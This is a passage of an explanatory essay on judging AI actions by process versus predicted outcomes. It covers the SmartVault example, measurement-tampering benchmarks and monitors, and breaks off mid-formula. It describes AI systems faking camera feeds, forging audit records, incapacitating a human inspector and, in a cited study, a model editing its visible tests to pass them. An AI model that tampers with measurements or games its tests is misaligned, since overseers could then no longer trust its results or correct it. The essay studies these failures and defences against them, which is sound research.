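# Predicting Measurable Outcomes While Humans Judge Actions: Amplification, Debate and the Question of Competitiveness

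## Background: choosing actions whose workings people cannot follow

Predicting measurable outcomes while humans judge actions is a proposed way of using powerful AI systems safely. Learned models (programs fitted to data rather than built from hand-written rules) forecast only things that somebody can later measure. People decide what to do, and other AI systems help them think it through. People can take the forecasts into account, but they don't choose an action merely because its predicted results look good.

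The proposal addresses a worry about systems capable enough to search through a vast number of plans, many too complicated for any person to follow, and pick the one whose results are likely to look best. This would often work very well, but the chosen plan might not be the best one, and the people in charge could not tell by reading it.

### Measured results and opinions of actions

Training a machine learning system means adjusting it to improve some score. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that works on AI tools for reasoning, sorts systems by where that score comes from. It defines outcome-based systems as those that rely on end-to-end optimisation, with supervision of final results, and process-based systems as those that rely on breaking a task into pieces a person can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. So outcome-based training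 rewards a system for measured final results, whatever steps led to them, while process-based training rewards steps or actions because a judge, either a human or a model that imitates one, finds them sound in advance.

A search engine can be trained using measured results. Users rate the documents it returns, and training adjusts its parameters towards those that earn high ratings, without anyone having to explain why one document is better than another.

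Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them might turn to a reviewer of the research. There is no set of measured answers to train on, so confidence in the reviewer's conclusion has to come from how the reviewer reached it. The reviewer checks that the question is clear, that each study looked at people similar to the person asking, and that each was a randomised trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials, with an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the studies that fail and combines the rest. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the same basis. They had no record of a thousand earlier launches, but they understood its deployment plan and modules well.

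Many jobs allow either approach. Ought describes an adviser on business decisions such as trades, product launches and hiring. If trained on outcomes, it would learn to make choices that look good in hindsight, as measured by returns or another long-term metric. If trained on process, it would imitate choices that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. The supervisor's judgement is an example of action feedback, which rates how good a proposed action is before anyone knows the results. Ought also sketches a mixture, in which the system imitates human choices but uses an opaque predictor of long-term metrics to choose among actions that have passed human inspection and look about equally good.

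Ought has committed to the process-based approach and gives two reasons. First, outcome data for multi-decade forecasts or policy questions ranges from expensive to impossible to collect. Second, a system that optimises a measured outcome will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement. The drawback of relying on judges is that they can only reward what they can recognise as good.

Outcome-based training puts no such limit on a system and does not require people to be able to understand it. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training tuned all of MuZero's components together to maximise reward, so that component need not track anything a player would recognise as the state of the board. This hardly matters in a board game, where the rules determine who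 won, but in other settings someone has to check whether the result is good.

### The SmartVault

The best-known example of what can go wrong is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The vault has a camera and many actuators, such as doors and traps, that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robber. The owner can watch the room but does not know how to operate the actuators well, and so hands that job to an AI.

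The AI works in three stages. A learned predictor takes in what the camera has shown so far, together with a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. This is an outcome predictor: a learned model that forecasts what a measurement will show if a given action is taken. Next, people watch predicted videos and say how good each one looks, and a second model learns to imitate their verdicts. Finally a search procedure runs through many action sequences and executes the one with the highest score. In symbols, the vault carries out

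a* = argmax over a of E(P(o, a)),

where o is the camera footage so far, a is a candidate action sequence, P(o, a) is the predicted video and E is the imitated human verdict.

People in this system judge the predicted video rather than the action, because most of the action sequences are too complicated to follow. The design's appeal is that the owner benefits from plans that no guard could have devised or understood.

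An example with invented scores shows where it fails. Suppose the search considers three plans. The first bolts the door too late, so the predicted video shows an empty pedestal and scores 0.05. The second traps the robber after a struggle that leaves the diamond on the floor in plain sight, and its video scores 0.80. The third lets the robber leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a recording of it still in place. That video is flawless and scores 0.99, so the search returns the third plan. This happens without malice or malfunction, because E takes only the video as its input and nothing in the formula refers to what is actually in the room.

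This is measurement tampering, which means making a measurement look good without bringing about what it was meant to indicate. Replacing the diamond with a convincing fake would work as well as doctoring the camera.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add sensors, perhaps cameras that watch one another, or to have the evaluators look much harder, but they don't rely on these measures. The measures may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and they want methods that hold up in the worst case. They also dislike the prospect of the owner installing ever more equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a person to look inside amounts to adding one more sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

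### What the predictor "knows"

In the third plan, the evaluator sees a diamond and believes it is there. But the predictor could correctly forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the robber had left with the real one only if its internal computation somehow took the recording into account.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables in which each depends on certain others with stated probabilities. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the proposed actions, calculates the probabilities of the other variables' values, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because of tampering, the tampering has to appear among the intermediate variables. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real models are messier, but a method that fails even in this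 simple case gives little reason for confidence that it would work on them.

Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but does not report. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. The report's formal statement of the problem starts with an ordinary model and its training procedure. A solution must produce a modified model that does the original job about as well, takes a similar amount of computation to train and run, and can also answer questions in ordinary language. The modified model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

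Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knows", but they offer some informal tests. The question should be about something concrete in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the rival answers should differ a lot. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and the model's predictions should be accurate because of that feature. A vault that correctly predicts the camera image because it has planned for a fake diamond clearly meets these tests.

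One can give the predictor a question-answering component, which the report calls a reporter, and train it on cases easy enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's internal picture into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. They differ only when tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the first reporter, which is the honest one.

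In a contest held soon after the report appeared, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals on the problem and awarded $274,000 for the better ones. Experiments on real language models give some grounds for hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), for instance, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes on the middle layers carried over well from easy examples to hard ones, even in contexts where the model had been trained to output something other than the truth. These results leave open whether probes would work in the worst case, in which a model may represent the world in a way quite alien to ours.

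When people judge the action instead of the video, plans are no longer selected for producing the best-looking video, but this does not give people the facts they are missing. According to an answer to the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, but is concerned about cases where the model understands something that the humans do not. A judge who approves a plan without understanding a crucial consequence makes the same mistake as the vault owner, but at an earlier stage.

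Researchers have two main ideas for helping the judge, amplification and debate. Amplification strengthens a human judge by splitting a question into smaller ones that AI assistants answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has access to that same model, and the cycle repeats. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which case is better. Researchers hope that a person can often tell which of two arguments is stronger on a question they could not have answered alone.

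### Transformative AI and the price of caution

How well such a judge must perform depends on how far AI has advanced. The usual landmark is transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter this definition imagine something too small. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On the chart Open Philanthropy published, the change after the first industrial revolution is much larger than any change associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

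*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use "transformative AI" more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Even the stricter sense is open to argument. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of. A claim that a method will work "until transformative AI" is therefore imprecise about when that period ends. Limiting the claim to that period is still useful, because a method might keep pace with its rivals for years and then fall behind.

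In this field, a method is competitive if it keeps pace with the best unsafe way of building a system for the same job, needing few extra resources and giving up little performance. Hubinger divides competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. He insists on both because safety alone is easy to achieve. Doing nothing carries no direct risk of catastrophe, but it leaves the world as exposed as it was. Christiano and colleagues use a narrower test for ELK, under which a solution can require only a little more computation than training the same system without any safeguard.

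Suppose the vault's owner stops searching over predicted videos and has expert guards approve every plan in advance. Training requires thousands of judgements, and the guards might need hours for each, in which case the approach would fail on training competitiveness. Or they might judge quickly but reject every plan they cannot follow, including the only one that would have stopped an unusually clever robber. The vault would then perform worse, and a customer with a valuable diamond may well buy from somebody else.

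Christiano and colleagues themselves note that one could avoid the danger by not building systems that select incomprehensible plans for their predicted consequences. They do not want to depend on this, because if selecting plans that way turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to do it and may go ahead despite the risks. The value of the proposal depends largely on whether that fear is justified, and so on whether developers can forgo search over predicted results and still build systems that people will want to use.

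## How prediction and judgement divide the work

An owner who stops searching over predicted videos can still use the predictor to forecast what the camera would show under each plan, which is useful for choosing between plans. Under the proposal, the forecasts go to a judge who also examines the plans themselves, and the judge's ratings determine which plan is carried out.

### The procedure

The work runs in four steps.

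1. A person or an AI system proposes several candidate actions, preferably with reasons. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the essay that sets out the spectrum from process to outcomes, imagines an advanced system in which every action comes from a suggester that attaches its reasoning, and another part of the system checks that reasoning for errors.
2. Outcome predictors forecast the same list of measurements for every candidate. The people running the system fix this list beforehand, because a proposer free to choose the measurements could choose the ones on which its own plan does well. Each item should be a well-scoped observable, which is a quantity that people can measure soon, cheaply and independently, and that the actions under consideration cannot easily falsify.
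3. The judge reads the forecasts alongside everything else that bears on the action, such as what it consists of, how it is supposed to work, how similar actions have gone and what critics object to. Amplification or debate helps with the parts the judge could not assess alone. The judge then rates the action.
4. The ratings select an action or train a policy, which is a program that chooses actions by itself. For a single large decision, people can simply carry out the candidate with the highest rating. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a policy, or a model that imitates the judge.

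The predictor's developers record the measurements taken after each action and adjust the model until its forecasts match them. Training rewards accuracy, so a correct forecast of a bad result counts as much as a correct forecast of a good one. The judge gives action feedback, rating each action before its result. Judges can still learn from experience, as doctors do, but nobody later rewards the policy because a measurement came out well.

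Christiano and colleagues give an example of why the timing matters. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. At that point the viewer would tell the system that showing the advertisement was a good idea. Before watching it, the same person could not have predicted its effect on them, but could have compared the futures that follow from many advertisements. In almost all of those futures they think the paperclip outcome is bad, which is a good reason to distrust the one in which they love it.

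A careless choice of measurements can undo this protection. Suppose the predictions include how satisfied people will be with the decision in five years. A judge who cannot make sense of the predicted future will be tempted to rely on that figure, since the people living then presumably understand their situation better. The judge is then repeating a judgement made in hindsight, and training favours any action that leads people to report satisfaction later, including manipulating them.

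### What the rule forbids

Let f(a) be the list of forecasts for action a, and let e(a) be everything else the judge can find out about it. The judge's rating is J(a, f(a), e(a)), and the procedure selects

a* = argmax over a of J(a, f(a), e(a)).

It forbids

a* = argmax over a of U(f(a)),

where U is any rule that scores the forecasts alone. U could be a single number, such as predicted profit, or an elaborate weighted sum of fifty measurements. In the SmartVault, f(a) was the predicted video and U was a model of how people rated videos. Human opinion was therefore part of the forbidden formula too, and it didn't help because the people had seen only the video.

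If two actions with identical forecasts could never receive different ratings, J has become a version of U, even if there is a human in the system. This can happen without any change to the code, for example when a tired judge with two hundred proposals to review before lunch approves them on the predicted numbers alone.

The rule does allow a system to search through many candidates for the one with the highest rating. If there are enough candidates, the judge will overrate some of them, and the search could pick one of those. Amplification and debate have to make such mistakes rare.

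### A hospital chooses a protocol

Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to come back within 30 days of going home, and it can choose from three discharge protocols. An outcome predictor forecasts a readmission rate of 12% under protocol A, 9% under B and 4% under C, so a search for the lowest predicted rate picks C.

The judge starts by asking why C does so much better than B. AI assistants split this into smaller questions about which patients C treats differently, where those patients go, and who counts them if they fall ill again. The answers show that C moves frail patients to care homes that send relapsing residents to another hospital, whose admissions never enter the first hospital's records. With those patients counted, the true rate under C is 15%, so the judge rejects C and approves B.

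For every 1,000 patients discharged under C, the records would show 40 readmissions, but the actual number would be 150. Under B there would be 90, all of them recorded. The search's choice of C would therefore lead to 60 more readmissions than the judge's choice of B, while the official figures showed 50 fewer. The predictor correctly forecast recorded readmissions, which is what the hospital asked it for.

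Now suppose the forecasts are the same, but C's combination of drug timings, ward moves and follow-up calls really does bring readmissions down to 4%, for reasons no judge can follow even with the best assistance. The judge asks the same questions, gets no satisfactory answers and approves B again. This time the rule leaves the readmission rate five percentage points higher than it would have been under C, which means 50 avoidable readmissions for every 1,000 patients.

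| Protocol | Forecast | True rate if C hides readmissions | True rate if C works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| B | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| C | 4% | 15% | 4% |

The forecast column fits both situations, so the hospital cannot use it to tell which one it is in. Let p be the probability that C merely hides readmissions. The expected true rate under C is then

15p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 11p per cent,

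which is below B's 9% whenever p is less than 5/11, or about 45%. A judge who puts the chance of a trick at 30% should expect a rate of 7.3% under C. If the hospital cares only about the average number of readmissions, refusing C in that situation is a mistake.

The best defence of the rule is that p depends on how the hospital found C. If three doctors each wrote a protocol in good faith, it would be bad luck if one hid readmissions. But a search through ten million protocols returns whatever lowers the recorded number, whether by preventing readmissions or hiding them. Suppose that among protocols with a forecast of 4%, nine hide readmissions for every one that prevents them. Then p is 0.9 and the expected true rate under C is 13.9%, which is worse than under A. Nobody knows the real ratio for hospitals, let alone for the decisions that advanced AI systems might make, so the argument for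 the rule depends on a guess that tricks will be common among the options a powerful search selects.

The judge could also ask for a trial before approving or rejecting C. The hospital would try C on 200 patients and phone each of them after a month to ask whether they had been back to any hospital. If the calls confirm the 4%, the judge has a reason besides the original forecast to approve C, even though its workings remain obscure. The rule's only drawbacks are then the expense of the trial and a delay of a month or two. A trial works well for hospital discharge, where results arrive quickly and a bad protocol is easy to withdraw. It would be much less useful for a policy whose effects take thirty years to appear or for an action that nobody can reverse.

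### How much the forecasts may decide

In the hospital, forecasts serve as advice. The 4% figure gave the judge something to investigate, and the judge could give it a lot of weight or none. In the SmartVault, at the other extreme, the forecast is the objective, and the system takes whichever action has the best predicted numbers.

The mixed version of Ought's business adviser uses forecasts of long-term metrics to break ties between actions that people already consider about equally good. It searches over predicted results, but only among actions that people have already judged acceptable.

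How safe this is depends on what counts as a tie. Suppose the judge rates actions out of ten, and the system shortlists every action within some tolerance, ε, of the highest rating, then picks the one with the best forecast. If ε is zero, the forecast matters only when ratings are exactly equal. If ε is ten, every action makes the shortlist, so the system is doing the forbidden search for the best forecast among all actions. Say the hospital's judge gives A a 6, B a 7 and C a 3. With a tolerance of one point, the shortlist is A and B, and the system picks B. With a tolerance of four points, the shortlist also includes C, and the system picks C because its forecast of 4% is the best.

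Ought doesn't put a number on "similarly good", so whoever runs the system would have to choose a margin. They could later widen it little by little whenever the results were disappointing. Ought expects strong pressure to tune systems towards overall metrics, which adds to this concern.

A tie-breaker also makes the judge's oversights more harmful. If the judge had missed the care homes and given C a 7 as well, the system would have chosen C even with ε at zero. When a judge wrongly rates a deceptive plan level with an honest one, the deceptive plan tends to win the tie because the deception raises its forecast. But a tie-breaker recovers some of the benefit that caution loses. If C really worked, and the judge found it sound without seeing why it should be better than B, the hospital would get its five points. With the long-term metrics in Ought's version, it may also be years before anybody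 can check whether the predictor was right.

Ought's other intermediate systems differ in how much they rely on measured results. In one design for a search engine, people break the judgement of a web page into questions, such as whether its author is an expert, and a small neural network learns to answer each one. User ratings determine only the weights for combining the answers. WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, relies on measured results more. People design its overall sequence of stages, but it learns which searches to make from whether they lead to highly rated final answers. This learned search strategy is much harder for a person to inspect than a few weights.

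The training method MONA adds a reward for immediate results to a human rating of how much sense the action makes in the long term. AXRP (2025), a podcast about risks from AI, covered it in an interview with the researcher David Lindner.

These designs and the proposal all use some outcome-based training. Ought points out that every neural network learns its internal workings from how well the whole network performs, so nobody designs the individual pieces. Ought also mentions Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services, each with a clearly defined role but trained on outcomes. An outcome predictor fits that description well. Its insides may be completely opaque, but its role is limited to forecasting measurements, and people can later compare its forecasts with what happened.

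### From approval-directed agents to the full combination

The idea of choosing actions by human approval is older than the SmartVault. In 2014 Christiano described what he called an approval-directed agent, using an overseer named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction*, from about a year later, reduces this to picking the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is how highly the person in charge would rate a after careful thought. He compares this with a design in which people write down a utility function, a formula for how good each state of the world is, and build an agent to maximise it.

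Part of the appeal was that mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might pursue it with great skill and have reason to hide the error. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which is a serious handicap if Hugh is a mediocre player. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving them together, with the agent helping to make the overseer more capable, an idea that developed into amplification.

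Christiano also noticed that the scale of the ratings matters. A judge who only marks the best option each time will train a policy to take small risks of disaster. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so he crosses. Hugh could instead rate actions by how good their results would be, with, say, 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for the detour and 0 for a collapse. Arthur then expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for the detour, so he takes the detour.

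In the 2014 design, Arthur forecasts Hugh's opinion, and no separate model forecasts a fixed list of measurements for Hugh to read. The 2021 ELK report included a predictor of measurements, but put it inside a search. Ought's April 2022 essay gives Christiano and the researcher Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas in it.

Uesato describes the whole combination in a commentary on the ELK report. He suggests using outcome predictors only for various well-scoped observables, and relying mainly on human understanding, strengthened by amplification or debate, for feedback on which actions are best. This suggestion takes up a few sentences at the end of a longer argument for putting judgements before results. He leaves open who proposes the candidate actions, how a judge should weigh a forecast, and whether a forecast may ever break a tie.

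Uesato's comments elsewhere help explain why he would give so much of the work to judges. In a discussion of whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check would stay honest on those they cannot, he put the chance that the proposed experiments would give a negative result at more than 80%, which he called a really rough number. He was much more hopeful about helping people to supervise. On that view, there are few or no decisions that people would always get wrong. AI systems trained on questions people can check would help with the hard ones by summarising the arguments on each side or guiding the judge through a series of smaller questions.

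In the hospital example, this means assuming that the second situation, in which C works but no amount of help can show why, hardly ever arises. Uesato's view is an informed opinion from a forum discussion, and he offered no measurements of how often the situation arises. If it is common among the decisions that matter most, following the rule will mean losing important benefits from options like C.

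### What the procedure leaves open

The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues proposes another way to use human judgement, with a much easier task for the judge. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and chooses which one to trust with later decisions. If one version has eaten properly and the other has missed a meal, the choice is easy. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and the process continues for a long time, until somebody is wise enough to say what they want from the distant future. No single comparison is difficult, but each depends on an AI that answers truthfully about what is happening to the people in its predictions, so the plan needs a solution to ELK. The combination that Uesato describes does not need one, but its judge has to understand proposed actions well enough to rate them, which for an advanced system could be far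 harder than noticing a missed meal.

Someone also has to decide how large an action judges should rate. Judges cannot approve every operation inside a computer, because working out whether they would approve one takes many more operations, which would also need approval. They have to rate larger units and let ordinary programs handle the details. The size of the unit affects what they notice. An order to move one frail patient to a care home looks harmless, and a judge might approve hundreds of them. A judge would see the problem with protocol C only by looking at the whole protocol and asking what happens to its patients afterwards. A ten-year plan for the entire hospital would include that information too, but judges would probably miss it among the other details.

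The source of the candidates also matters. If an AI trained on outcomes wrote protocol C, the AI may contain information about why an odd-looking step is there that neither the predictor nor the judge has. Similarly, a plagiarist knows where a passage came from, but a reader who has only the finished essay may find the copying very hard to detect. Requiring the proposer to give its reasoning helps the judge, provided that reasoning is what actually led to the proposal.

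One reader of Ought's essay doubted that judges should spend their time this way. The reader thought it easier to predict how a system will fail from knowing which outcome it was trained for than from reading thousands of lines of human-written code that does the same job. On this view, people might do better to spend their limited attention for supervision on specifying the outcome more carefully.

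The hospital example partly supports this objection. If the observables had included readmissions to any hospital, the forecast for C would have been 15%, and even a crude search would have rejected C. But the staff would have had to know beforehand that the missing patients mattered, and they learned this only because a judge asked where C was sending people. Measuring outcomes and judging actions therefore both seem worth doing. The choice of measurements matters a good deal, because the more reliable they are, the fewer tricks the judge has to catch unaided.

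## What makes an observable safe to predict and choose by

The hospital's count of its own readmissions was quick and cheap to collect, but protocol C could lower it without helping anyone. A well-scoped observable has to meet several conditions, and one that meets most of them can still mislead the people who rely on it.

### Five conditions

The result should arrive soon, so that developers can correct the predictor and see whether the correction helped. They can do this a dozen times a year if results take a month, but if results take ten years, people will spend a decade acting on unchecked forecasts.

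The measurement should be independent, meaning that neither the system proposing the action nor the action itself controls the instrument, the records or the person who reads them.

A good reading should be harder to fake than to earn honestly. Having an independent party take the reading doesn't guarantee this, because a skilled forger can deceive an auditor who has no connection with the firm.

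The observable should be close to what people want. For example, a school can record attendance promptly and accurately without finding out whether its pupils can read.

Lastly, the forecast should not alter the result. If a newspaper publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

| Observable | Soon | Independent | Costly to falsify | Close to what people want | Unaffected by the forecast |
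|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test after 30 days | Yes | Yes, with an outside laboratory | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Software test suite | Yes | Only if the code cannot reach the tests | Only if the code cannot reach the tests | Partly | Yes |
| Camera image | Yes | Depends on the actions | Depends on the actions | Fairly | Usually |
| Satisfaction survey | Yes | Weakly | No | Partly | Often not |
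| "People are doing well in ten years" | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The blood test does best. Suppose a doctor is choosing a treatment for high cholesterol, and the observable is the patient's cholesterol level after 30 days. An outside laboratory with no stake in the result measures it, and the easiest way to get a low reading is to have low cholesterol. A patient might diet strictly for the last few days, or stop taking the tablets after hearing that they probably won't work, but the effect is likely to be small. The test's weak point is its closeness to what the patient wants, which is to avoid a heart attack in twenty years' time. A drug could also lower cholesterol while damaging the liver.

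A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Running it takes minutes, and developers can do so as often as they like. But if the system that writes the code can also edit the tests, deleting a failing test is easier than fixing the bug. Even tests that nobody can edit may cover too little. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first and ignores the second. It passes its tests because they check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

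Whether a camera image is well-scoped depends on what actions the AI can take. The SmartVault's camera gives good evidence about the diamond if the AI can only lock and unlock doors, but hardly any if the AI also controls the building's wiring. A measurement can therefore stop being adequate when a system becomes more capable or gains access to new equipment, even if the measurement stays the same.

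In a satisfaction survey, the people affected by an action also provide the measurement. A phone company can raise its ratings by fixing faults faster, but it can do so more cheaply by telling staff to plead for top marks at the end of every call. The forecast can also affect the ratings, because staff who hear that a new script should earn 95% approval may invite only satisfied customers to respond.

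"People are doing well in ten years" comes closest to what people want, but it fails every other condition. It is not yet a measurement, because somebody would have to decide whether to count incomes, lifespans or people's own reports of how they are doing, and each of those needs checking against the same conditions. Ten years is also long enough for an action to change who does the measuring.

Closeness tends to conflict with the other conditions, because the things people care about most are slow, diffuse and open to interpretation, while the things they can measure quickly and securely are usually small pieces of what they care about. A system that chooses by readings alone badly needs closeness, since it will sacrifice whatever the readings leave out. A judge can manage with less. The doctor knows that cholesterol reflects only part of a patient's health and can ask about the liver,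 but medical knowledge doesn't help if the laboratory reports are forged. Partial measurements are therefore much less of a problem for a judge than fake ones.

### Searching for the best reading

How good a measurement has to be also depends on how hard people select on it. Suppose each action has a true value, and we measure that value plus an error. The values and errors are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

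The readings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 actions has a reading of about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of readings, so on average each accounts for half of any reading. The winning action is therefore worth about 1.8, and the rest of its reading is error.

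The chosen action is worth less than its reading, but the search still helped, because an action picked at random would be worth 0 on average. Searching more widely helps further. With ordinary errors, the action with the highest reading out of 10,000 is worth about 2.7.

Now suppose that one action in 1,000 falsifies its reading, so that it shows 10 whatever the action is worth, and that these actions are worth 0 on average, like any others. A reading of 10 without falsification is so unlikely that a search that includes a falsifying action will almost always choose one.

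| Actions searched | Value of the winner if none falsify | Chance that the search includes a falsifier | Value of the winner when one in 1,000 falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

Falsifying actions hardly matter in a search through 10 candidates, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly picks one, and all the benefit of searching disappears. The expected value is highest when the search covers between 100 and 200 actions. If falsifying actions also did harm, with an average value of −5, a search through 1,000 actions would have an expected value of about −2.3, leaving people worse off than choosing at random.

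Someone who tested the measurement on ten or twenty actions would probably find nothing wrong with it. The problem would appear later, when a faster computer searched more actions and found one with a better reading than any before.

If a second sensor's ordinary errors are independent of the first's, averaging the two readings raises the value of the best of 100 actions from about 1.8 to 2.0. The much larger benefit is that a falsifier now has to fool both sensors. If one action in 1,000 can fool each sensor, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one action in a million can fool both. A search through 10,000 actions then has a 1% chance of including one, and a search through ten million is practically certain to. The second sensor therefore makes a search a thousand times larger about as safe as before, but it doesn't make an unlimited search safe. The two abilities may well be related,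 for example if both sensors send their data through the same computer. These calculations support Christiano and colleagues, who would add sensors to the vault but not rely on them.

If people chose an action for reasons unrelated to its reading, they would pick a falsifier one time in 1,000, however many candidates they considered. A judge who treats forecasts as advice falls between this case and a search for the highest reading, and gets closer to the search the more weight they give the forecasts. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. Nobody knows the true rate for any important class of decisions, but it probably rises as the available actions become more powerful.

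### Catching tampering

If a model can predict a falsified reading, its internal workings may contain signs of the falsification. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2023 with four text datasets. Each example describes some events and comes with several yes-or-no measurements. The trusted examples are simple, and their measurements always agree with the truth. In some untrusted examples, all the measurements are positive even though the outcome is bad. The task is to tell these fake successes from real ones without any true labels for the untrusted examples.

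One collection turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. In each program, a vault holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber each take some actions. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, all three checks pass although the robber has taken the diamond, because a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the code that reports shine and prints the description.

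Another collection has stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to forge the website and transaction records instead of earning the money. The remaining collections are about properties of rewritten texts and whether a piece of code is correct.

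Roger and colleagues first trained models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways to turn them into tampering detectors. One method trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. If the shine check passes and the hardness check fails, something odd has probably happened, perhaps a failed attempt at tampering, and a probe that recognises such cases may also recognise attempts that succeeded. Another method strips the model's internal activity of information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples, hoping it will learn to detect the truth instead.

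They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how good they were. According to the results section, none comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, while according to the discussion, they almost match it. On the stories, the probe for disagreeing measurements did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on trusted stories tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. On code correctness, no technique did better than the simplest baselines, although the underlying models also predicted the measurements poorly there.

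The examples were fixed in advance, so no system was trying to get past the detectors. The code and text collections also lack cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think makes them considerably less realistic. Both limitations make it hard to say how well the techniques would work against a system that had learned to tamper.

Another approach is to look for anything unusual in a model's internal activity, without assuming what form the tampering will take. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, where models learned to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question, such a detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a weakness in that test: every normal example contained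 the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that Alice was missing. They repeated the work with 16 names in each role, some of them new to the detectors, and the task usually became harder. With one method, the average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low.

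*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that learns to cheat during training. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had three turns to solve each programming problem, and in one version of the task it could edit the visible tests as well as its own code. Twelve hidden tests checked whether the code worked. Training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and rewarded the model for passing the visible tests. The model cheated in 82–91% of its passing solutions. The prompts deliberately encouraged such shortcuts, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use.

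Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as it writes code. Combined with simple features of the finished files, it ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem with a score of 0.997. They trained it to recognise every attempted shortcut, including those that failed. When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating mostly ranked failed shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work, presumably because they had learned to recognise success as much as cheating.

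They then used a version of the monitor that reads only internal activity to penalise cheating during training. The reward was

R − λψ,

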